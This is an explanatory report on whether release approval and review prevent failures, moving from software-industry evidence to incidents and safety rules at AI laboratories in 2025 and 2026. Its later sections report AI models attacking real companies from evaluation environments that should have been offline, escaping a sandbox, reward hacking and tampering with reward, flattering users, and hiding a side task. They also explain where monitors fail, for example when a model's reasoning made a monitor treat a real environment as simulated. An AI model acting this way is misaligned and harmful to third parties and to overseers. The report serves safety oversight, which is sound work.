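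### Does outside approval prevent failures?

After a loss like Knight's, a company may want a board of senior people to approve every release. The main evidence against such boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys organisations about how they build and release software. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported its early results in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

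Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes Forsgren, Humble and Kim's conclusion about outside approval. Organisations that required it took longer to put changes into use, released less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their change fail rate, the share of releases that cause a problem, was no better. The three judged outside approval worse than having no approval process at all.

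DORA's guidance *Streamlining change approval* takes the same position, based on its 2019 survey, which found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. The survey also supported the explanation that slow approval can backfire because teams save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. DORA recommends peer review when an engineer merges code, supported by automated tests. It would keep boards for coordinating teams and for business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner.

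These correlations do not show what would happen if a company abolished its board. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies set up boards after a series of failed releases, and others do so to comply with financial regulations. If troubled companies are more likely to have boards, a useful board might bring a high failure rate down to the average, and a survey would find no difference. Well-managed companies may also release reliable software and trust their engineers enough not to have a board. The finding on speed is more plausibly causal, since waiting for a board takes time.

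Surveys found no benefit from approval in preventing failures, so "worse than no approval process" goes beyond that evidence. The change fail rate also counts a broken web page and a $460 million loss as one failed change each. A laboratory can therefore learn little from this measure about whether a board would prevent a rare and irreversible mistake.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that firms' approval boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some rejected none in 2019. These boards may still have improved the changes, because engineers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them, and may withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023), which quotes the regulator, therefore goes too far in arguing that a board that approves everything is not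 a control. A laboratory could check whether its own board has an effect by counting the proposals people changed or withdrew because of it. If there are almost none, the board is probably only delaying work.

### What review does besides finding errors

Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as a way to transfer knowledge, citing earlier work that includes a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird. Even if colleagues rarely find anything wrong with a senior engineer's code, when one of them reviews a change, the company gains a second person who understands it. This may be most valuable for experts' code, which is often the hardest for anyone else to repair when its author is away.

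DORA mentions another purpose, which regulators call segregation of duties, of ensuring that no one person controls a change from beginning to end. This protects the company against fraud and stolen accounts as well as mistakes. The need for it doesn't depend on the skill of the person making the change, and exempting senior staff would defeat it because they usually have the widest access.

### When AI writes most of the code

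Peer review depends on colleagues having time to read, and AI tools have made that time much scarcer. A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

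| Measure | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Some of that increase would probably have happened without AI, and the researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is 1.46 times. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more changes without comment. The share of human-reviewed changes with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. An approval without comment, like a ticked box in Ontario's operating rooms, does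 not prove that anyone paid attention.

The obvious measures of quality did not get much worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues also call the merge rate "essentially flat", although the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

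This may be partly because the lost human review had little effect, but AI review expanded as human review shrank, so the company did not test having no review at all. Developers may also have sent their safer changes through with less review. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and outages, and conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

Some defects also take months to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) relays Microsoft's initial report on a worldwide outage of its office services in November 2026. Microsoft had released a faulty fix in July that caused no visible trouble for more than three months, until a particular kind of load made its servers lock up. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A count of changes that developers reversed within two weeks would have missed this faulty fix.

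*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public open-source repositories from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the coding agents were in use, so AI seems to have widened an exemption they already had in practice.

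Code that receives more comments can still be merged faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although those from four out of five agents received more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjustment for size and author. Some agents may get simpler tasks, which would explain part of the difference.

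*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests that people made with AI. Most closed with no explicit review, and contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Projects normally scrutinise outsiders more than the people who know the code best. Perhaps polished code from an AI tool makes a newcomer look more expert than she is. If so, reviewers can no longer judge how much checking a change needs from how competent the code looks.

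### Amazon and the disputed sign-off rule

After a series of failures on its shopping site, Amazon reportedly planned in March 2026 to make junior and mid-level staff get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology, set out the plan in an email, according to a Financial Times report described in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

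Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site in internal documents seen by CNBC. It is unclear whether Amazon ever adopted the sign-off rule, so the episode doesn't show whether such a rule works.

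Amazon has confirmed a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. It introduced the rule after a small outage at its cloud business in December 2025, which the Financial Times blamed on an AI coding tool and Amazon blamed on an employee's misconfigured access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that colleagues had not always reviewed code that employees produced with the tool.

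The peer review rule seems better than the reported sign-off rule because it applies to a risky action whoever takes it. The sign-off rule would leave out senior engineers' own changes, which would be a large omission, since He et al. found that AI increased output by about as much among senior engineers as among junior ones. It would also send a growing amount of work to a small group of people who have more of their own code to deal with. Many of them would probably approve changes without reading them.

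DORA similarly warns against treating all changes alike and recommends flagging risky ones for extra scrutiny. A lab could ask for a careful second reading when a change affects a grader or a sandbox, and let any researcher, senior or junior, fix a chart without one.

### Moving the check into the tools

Human reviewers do many comparisons that a computer can do better. A short program, run at every release, could have checked whether all eight of Knight's servers had the same code. DORA recommends building security checks into the development platform instead of doing them by hand. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has used AI to turn its written engineering standards into checks that it enforces throughout development, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026).

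An Amazon engineer describes a manual approval process in Strategize Your Career's *Scaling Software Engineering with AI*. When he joined the team at Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, engineers prepared each release by copying long version codes into documents, linking test results and collecting approvals from several leaders. He thought this gave everyone a false sense of security, because people make mistakes when they compare long codes by eye. This is one engineer's recollection and he gives no failure rates, but a skilled person would understandably resent the work.

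Automation removes much of the conflict between checks and expertise. An automated test runs after an expert has done the work, so it doesn't interrupt her, and it needs her attention only if it fails. Nobody has to correct a more senior colleague, as the nurses at Johns Hopkins did, and she doesn't have to wait for someone who has gone home. She can also use her expertise to write the test, so that what she learned from one leaking grader protects every later environment, including those she builds when tired.

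If an engineer thinks an automated test is wrong, she can show its author a case where it blocks good work, and correcting the test will help everyone. If a manual rule seemed wrong, she would more likely skip the step on her own, and nobody else would learn that the rule was faulty.

Tests, however, check only for problems that someone anticipated, and if they fail harmless changes too often, people will learn to override them. Roda explains in *When nobody checks the work* that in both the Microsoft outage and a US-wide halt to flight departures the next day, a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards did not detect or contain. An AI reviewer can look for a wider range of problems than a fixed test, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools. If similar models write and review the code, they may also miss the same problems. A check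 built into the tools also fails if an employee can bypass it, as someone did with the required review at xAI.

For experienced engineers, then, automated tests suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a grader's input contains the chain of thought or whether a sandbox can reach the internet. A colleague who knows the work should review questions that require judgement, such as whether a reward encourages cheating, a common source of errors in RL environments. A board that is not close to the work is poorly placed to do either, though it may still need to decide whether the company should accept a risk that everyone understands.

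DORA advises making the normal process fast and reliable enough to use for emergency changes too. If a laboratory's tests finished in minutes, senior staff would also have fewer good reasons to ask for an exemption.

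## What went wrong at AI laboratories in 2025 and 2026, and would a procedure have caught it?

Knight Capital found out about its missed server within an hour because the firm was losing money. Some faults at AI laboratories have gone unnoticed for months, and outsiders know about most of them only because the companies disclosed them. The companies explain much of what failed but rarely say who made the error or how experienced that person was, so their accounts can't show whether experts err less often than other staff. For each case, one can still ask whether the laboratory had a rule, whether people followed it, whether a check would have caught the fault, and roughly how much effort that check would have taken.

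### Graders that could read the model's reasoning

Anthropic had made a similar error before the one that let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, the earlier error exposed less than 0.01% of samples in Claude Opus 4.6's training, mostly near the end of the run. An older model, Claude Opus 4, had the same problem, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid it.

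By 2026 Anthropic did have a clear aim, writing in April that it does not train against the chain of thought, apart from this error and some filtering of data from earlier models. Nobody seems to have broken the rule on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's environments.

The rule protects a useful source of warnings. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2025, a model had to make all of a program's tests pass while a monitor read the model's reasoning, actions and final output. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. But once graders have seen the reasoning, it is hard to know what it means when such a monitor flags nothing.

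One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to complete a secret side task without revealing that it is doing so. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the error may have had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which alone could explain the rise.

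Alex Mallen of Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the fault in a few person-hours when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, before it reached Mythos Preview. He thinks a lasting process to catch most such environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. His simplest suggestion is for someone to check 100 randomly chosen grader inputs for reasoning that shouldn't be there.

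The arithmetic supports him for the larger error. If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one affected episode is above 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). The table also includes the 1.5% share that OpenAI reported for a similar error.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
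| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

These figures are for an inspector who recognises the fault whenever she sees it. An inspector who overlooked half the episodes affected by the 8% fault would still have a 98% chance of spotting at least one. But she has to know what to look for, and Mallen suspects that Anthropic may not have told people clearly enough that graders should not see the reasoning. He also points out that before a first training run there may be no representative set of environments to sample.

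A hundred random samples would almost certainly have missed the earlier, smaller error. Mallen suggests looking harder at the parts of training that most influence the final model, such as the end. If, hypothetically, a fault affected 0.01% of episodes and all of them fell within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes in that stretch, and 100 random samples from it would have a 63% chance of including the fault. An experienced researcher's judgement about where to look could therefore be more useful than a much larger random sample.

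Mallen proposes an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in a finished attempt and has the grader score the attempt again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader probably has access to the chain of thought. The test doesn't require anyone to remember a setting, and a laboratory could run it on thousands of attempts, more than a person could check.

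Mallen does not think these incidents are representative of how carefully Anthropic does its safety work. He notes that the company did not rely much on the chain of thought in its risk report, and he thinks it tries harder on the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it. That is a fair qualification, but it also suggests that a rule nobody treats as a priority needs an automatic check more than most rules do. Anthropic judged that errors it found in training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant risks with this model, but reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

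OpenAI discovered its version of the error after it built a system to detect graders with access to the chain of thought and ran it over past training. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that a measure of how well monitors could read the model stayed about the same. It also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and that measure did not change. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's findings.

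The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern was rare behaviour. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the model might learn to stop mentioning it without changing either measure. He thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

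He also warned against concentrating too much on this rule. A model can learn to write unrevealing reasoning from an earlier model's outputs, or because training on its final answers also affects its reasoning. The check would therefore protect only part of what makes the chain of thought useful. It is still worth the effort Mallen suggests it would take, particularly since OpenAI had to repeat some training to investigate the damage.

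### The month Anthropic stopped changing its environments

Anthropic already had a review process for RL environments when the larger error occurred. The company had noticed only late in Claude Sonnet 3.7's training run that the model tended to cheat, and it then began building tools to detect bad habits learned in training. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers (programs that sort transcripts by type) into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to decide what to do about each one the system flagged.

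There had been a warning in February, when Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments and went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits. The checks before training had not prevented the problem, but people watching the run noticed something odd.

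In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software, asked the environments' owners to test and repair them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it could enter another run. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations.

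This was more than 10% of environments already in use, after an automated review that was supposed to cover all of them. Anthropic does not break the figure down by seriousness or by who built the environments, so senior researchers may have done much better than average. But a researcher who thinks tonight's environment is fine may have built faulty ones before. If she has built 36 and each had a 10% chance of a fault, there is only about a 2% chance that all of them were sound. To be confident that they were, she would need to be far better than average or to have had someone examine them.

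Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. The company doesn't report how often this happened or how much the reviewers knew about the environments. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms may reasonably expect another, so the experience that makes her faster also makes her more likely to dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

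To find out what happens without such reviews, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model was prone to breaking out of its sandbox and attacking other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment makes it plausible that bad environments can cause serious harm, but it can't show how much damage one bad environment does, because faulty environments were far more concentrated than in a normal run, where perhaps one in ten is faulty.

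Monitoring during training offers some protection against flawed environments that pass review. When Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic reward hacks, it detected about 90% of them often enough for the hacks to count as a severe problem. It was unreliable when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. An experienced person with time to read the environment might do better than the monitor in these cases.

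A month's freeze is a long delay for a fast-moving company, although training could continue with the existing environments. Much of the delay came from doing the review work late. If Anthropic had slowed the arrival of new environments to match what its reviewers could handle, it would probably have had shorter delays spread over time and avoided training on some of the faulty environments. But productive teams would have had to wait, which is what the researcher in the evening objects to.

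### Evaluations with an open connection

On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began searching its records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. It found three within two days. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

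Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

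A fourth incident came to light in August. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, months before the other cases. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 runs, used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. The company found these only while gathering material for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incident as serious.

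The models were meant to be offline, but neither company had confirmed that they were. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests would have helped surface the problem sooner. In August it admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

A scripted connection test would probably have revealed the problem. Writing the script and running it before each evaluation might have taken an engineer about a day in total, though that is a guess. Reading a few transcripts afterwards would have been a much poorer check, because harmful use of the open connection was rare. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one.

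The misunderstanding resembles the practical drift that Snook described. Anthropic's staff may have known a lot about cybersecurity, and Irregular's staff certainly built tests for a living. More expertise would not have revealed to either side what the other had assumed, but a compulsory connection test would have.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was part of the simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of that explanation. The company reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted the evidence in ways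 that favoured continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so a connection test would have protected the companies that the models attacked. It would not have made the models less reckless, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed their recklessness. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A connection test would not have prevented it, because the institute had deliberately given the model access.

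Real-time monitoring might have helped in both situations. The harmful runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for someone to respond to an alarm. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that a monitor that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

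### A prompt change at 3:15 in the morning

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its answers to users of the social network X. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

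xAI did have a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". Of all these cases, this is the clearest departure, since somebody knew or should have known that the change needed a review and made it anyway. The company did not name the person or explain how he or she got round the process. It is also the only source for this account.

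A review would very likely have caught the change. A system prompt is written in ordinary language, so a colleague could have noticed an instruction to take a particular line on a political subject without any special skill. Reading it would have taken a few minutes, plus the time needed to find a colleague at that hour. The researcher who wants to start her run tonight is in a similar situation. One drawback of letting people act alone at 3 a.m. is that a laboratory can't tell in advance which of them are conscientious experts in a hurry.

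xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). After a first bypass, a reminder to follow the review process would have been a weak remedy. A hard stop that blocked any prompt change without a second person's approval would have been much stronger, provided that nobody could switch it off alone.

In May, xAI promised further checks on employees' ability to change the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. Publishing them lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, but only after it has taken effect, so it is useful in addition to the review, not as a replacement.

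### When the process worked and the release was still bad

OpenAI followed its usual review before it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

For the review, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions, checked it for dangerous behaviour, and then compared it with the existing version in an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". The results from the test questions and the A/B test looked good, but some of the experienced testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

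OpenAI launched the update, and later said that doing so was "the wrong call". The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Part of the problem was that the measurements shared a weakness with the training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test in effect measured whether users liked the result, and a model trained to please people will tend to do well on that. The testers were a more independent check because they compared the model with OpenAI's written principles and their own sense of how it should behave.

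Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the experts had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check before a release. It added that it can be hard to pin down what is odd about a model, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

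A better procedure could still have helped. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it. If the testers' unease had triggered a short delay and a closer look, somebody might well have thought to test for flattery. That could have taken a few days. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such problems even when the numbers look good.

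Of all these cases, this one gives the most support to trusting expertise over process, but only when experts want more caution than the procedure requires, as the testers did. A company that acts on such a warning loses a few days if the experts are wrong, whereas one that skips a check at an expert's request risks missing a problem the check would have caught.

### A flaw that nobody had listed

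OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's models got past a barrier that was meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that people had left open by mistake.

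A test of the sandbox's internet connection before the run might well have passed, because the way out depended on a flaw nobody knew about. A senior engineer relying on her judgement would have been no more likely to find it. Neither strict compliance nor an exemption for experts helps much against this kind of failure.

A laboratory can get some protection without knowing the flaw in advance. A second barrier may hold when the first fails, and a monitor can look for escape attempts without anyone having predicted the method. A laboratory can also have a capable model attack the sandbox under close supervision, so that the laboratory finds the weaknesses first. Anthropic has used its models in this way since it developed Mythos Preview. Such a test searches for unfamiliar faults as well as known ones, but a sandbox that survives it may still have a flaw that the model missed. These measures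 also take much more time and money than a ten-minute checklist.

OpenAI's disclosure of its unforeseen failure had one quick benefit elsewhere. It prompted a search in which Anthropic found an ordinary failure of its own, open connections that had been causing harm since January. Nobody at Anthropic, its partner or the affected companies had raised the alarm.

### Slips, missing rules, bypassed rules and surprises

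The time estimates below are rough. The first is Mallen's, the second is about how long Anthropic's freeze lasted, and the others are guesses based on the kind of work involved.

| Case | Main kind of failure | Check most likely to have caught it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders saw the chain of thought | Slip | Sample of grader inputs, or an automated test | A few hours to find it; about two weeks to build a lasting process |
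| Faulty RL environments | Slips and mistakes that an overloaded review let through | Review before use, with a limit on new environments | About a month when done all at once |
| Evaluations connected to the internet | Missing rule | Connection test before each evaluation | A day to set up, then seconds |
| Grok's prompt | Bypassed rule | Second person's approval, enforced by the software | Minutes for each change |
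| GPT-4o update | Partly unforeseen, partly a missing test | Test for flattery, or a delay when testers are uneasy | A few days |
| Hugging Face incident | Unforeseen | No simple check; extra barriers and live monitoring might have limited it | High and continuing |

Several cases could go in more than one group. The misconfigured graders look like a slip, but the slip lasted through three models because nothing reliably checked that the rule was followed. Anthropic's open connections began with a misunderstanding, which is a mistake, but they belong under missing rules because occasional misunderstandings are inevitable and no rule required anyone to test the result.

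Stricter enforcement might have stopped the change to Grok's prompt, but it would not have improved the GPT-4o release, because OpenAI had followed its process.

A brief check of a plain fact by any colleague would probably have caught the problems with the graders, the open connections and Grok's prompt. Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that the check would have been less useful if a very senior person had set up the grader or the sandbox.

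These cases are a skewed sample, because a company has little reason to publish a report when an expert skips a check and nothing goes wrong. They therefore can't show how often skipping a check saves time without causing harm, or how many hours researchers lose to checks that find nothing.

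## What do AI laboratories now require of their researchers, and who can waive it?

After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote new rules for how their staff train and test models. OpenAI decides when to apply its strictest rules based on how capable a model is and what it can access, such as code or the internet. An experienced researcher training a powerful model may therefore face more checks than a newcomer working on a weak one.

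### Before a training run

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The team behind a run has to explain how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it watches for trouble.

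OpenAI recommends keeping faulty environments out of training by having AI agents find and repair them and having people review the data as well. The Indian Express adds that developers should adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit a task, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a threshold beyond which the model may not proceed. Teams should also hide the chain of thought from graders and keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage, where nobody can edit them later. This protects the record from an agent that tries to hide what it did and from a researcher who changes a file by accident.

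Once the team has written its safety case, another staff member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. As 卜 describes it, any one of them can veto the run, so even the most experienced researcher can't approve her own run, and the head of research can't approve one if the head of safety objects.

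The dissent report seems the most useful part of this process. A colleague who reviews a senior researcher's work may not want to seem difficult, but the dissent report's author is assigned to find fault. Having several vetoes may add less than one would expect, because the leaders who hold them all read the same case and may want the same release date. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that managers at one level aren't the only people who can stop a run.

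OpenAI also wants safety to count in performance reviews, and wants the senior leader in charge of a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. This gives that leader a reason to take the work seriously, but it could also give her a reason to hide a small failure, as the Dutch squadron hid its workarounds. The write-once records would make that harder.

Whether the researcher can add her environment tonight depends on how her colleagues wrote the safety case for the run. If they argued that the run is safe because someone has reviewed every environment, adding an unreviewed one makes part of their argument false. If they relied on sampling environments and monitoring the run, she might be able to go ahead. OpenAI wants teams to have a plan for pausing all affected training as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, threatens to invalidate a safety case.

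The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's November account of its whole process also covers the safety reviews before internal and external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of that account, once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to much of the internet, the company's Slack messages and its code. The company can then no longer isolate the model, so it has to rely more on the model's training and on live monitoring.

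### After the run has started

OpenAI requires teams to pause flagged activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026). Programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

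Under the 30-minute rule, people who want to continue must show conclusively that the alert is false. A senior researcher's belief that it is probably false would not be enough. This is a sensible response to the problem Anthropic found, in which reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. But someone still has to judge what counts as conclusive, and OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected" to pause. Under the September guidelines, the system automatically pauses the run if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

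OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that when a researcher starts a job, her code requests an identification number. The job sends this number each time it needs output from a model, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. The 35-second delay comes from storing recent answers to these checks to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

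The whole sequence can take much longer than 35 seconds. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. If both steps take the full time, about an hour passes before a decision, which is still much shorter than the harmful runs in Anthropic's four incidents.

Control Room is a hard stop in the sense used here, and it is difficult for a researcher to get around. OpenAI placed it in the software that serves the models because research code changes often and is spread across many projects. A researcher therefore could not escape it just by editing her own job's code. If Control Room breaks down, every request for model output fails, so nobody can use an outage to run unchecked work. However, this also means that a fault in Control Room could halt research across the company.

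OpenAI also requires researchers to link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. Within about six weeks of the September guidelines, the company had a system that could enforce part of them. Control Room can confirm that a job has an approved case, but not that the case is sound, so a wrongly configured grader could go unnoticed even in a job that has one. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the research process may keep running after a stop, though without new output from the model.

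### Anthropic and the other laboratories

Anthropic's August rules mainly concern its work with outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that testers must commit to running evaluations in hardened sandboxes without internet access and to monitoring them continuously. Before a test, they have the model look for flaws in the sandbox under close human supervision. They must also check whether each task is possible, because a model that finds that its target is offline often tries other ways to finish and may go outside the test.

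These rules bind companies whose staff build security tests for a living. Anthropic did not accept their experience as a substitute for the checks, which is understandable after the misunderstanding with Irregular. The testers must find out whether a task is possible, which takes expertise because someone has to know how to solve it, but they can decide how to check.

Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and added similar protections to its RL environments. It blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, so researchers now have to ask for connections they might previously have had without knowing. It also reduced the number of people and automated accounts that can reach model weights or customer data.

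On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, specifies that the delay covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic told TechCrunch that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

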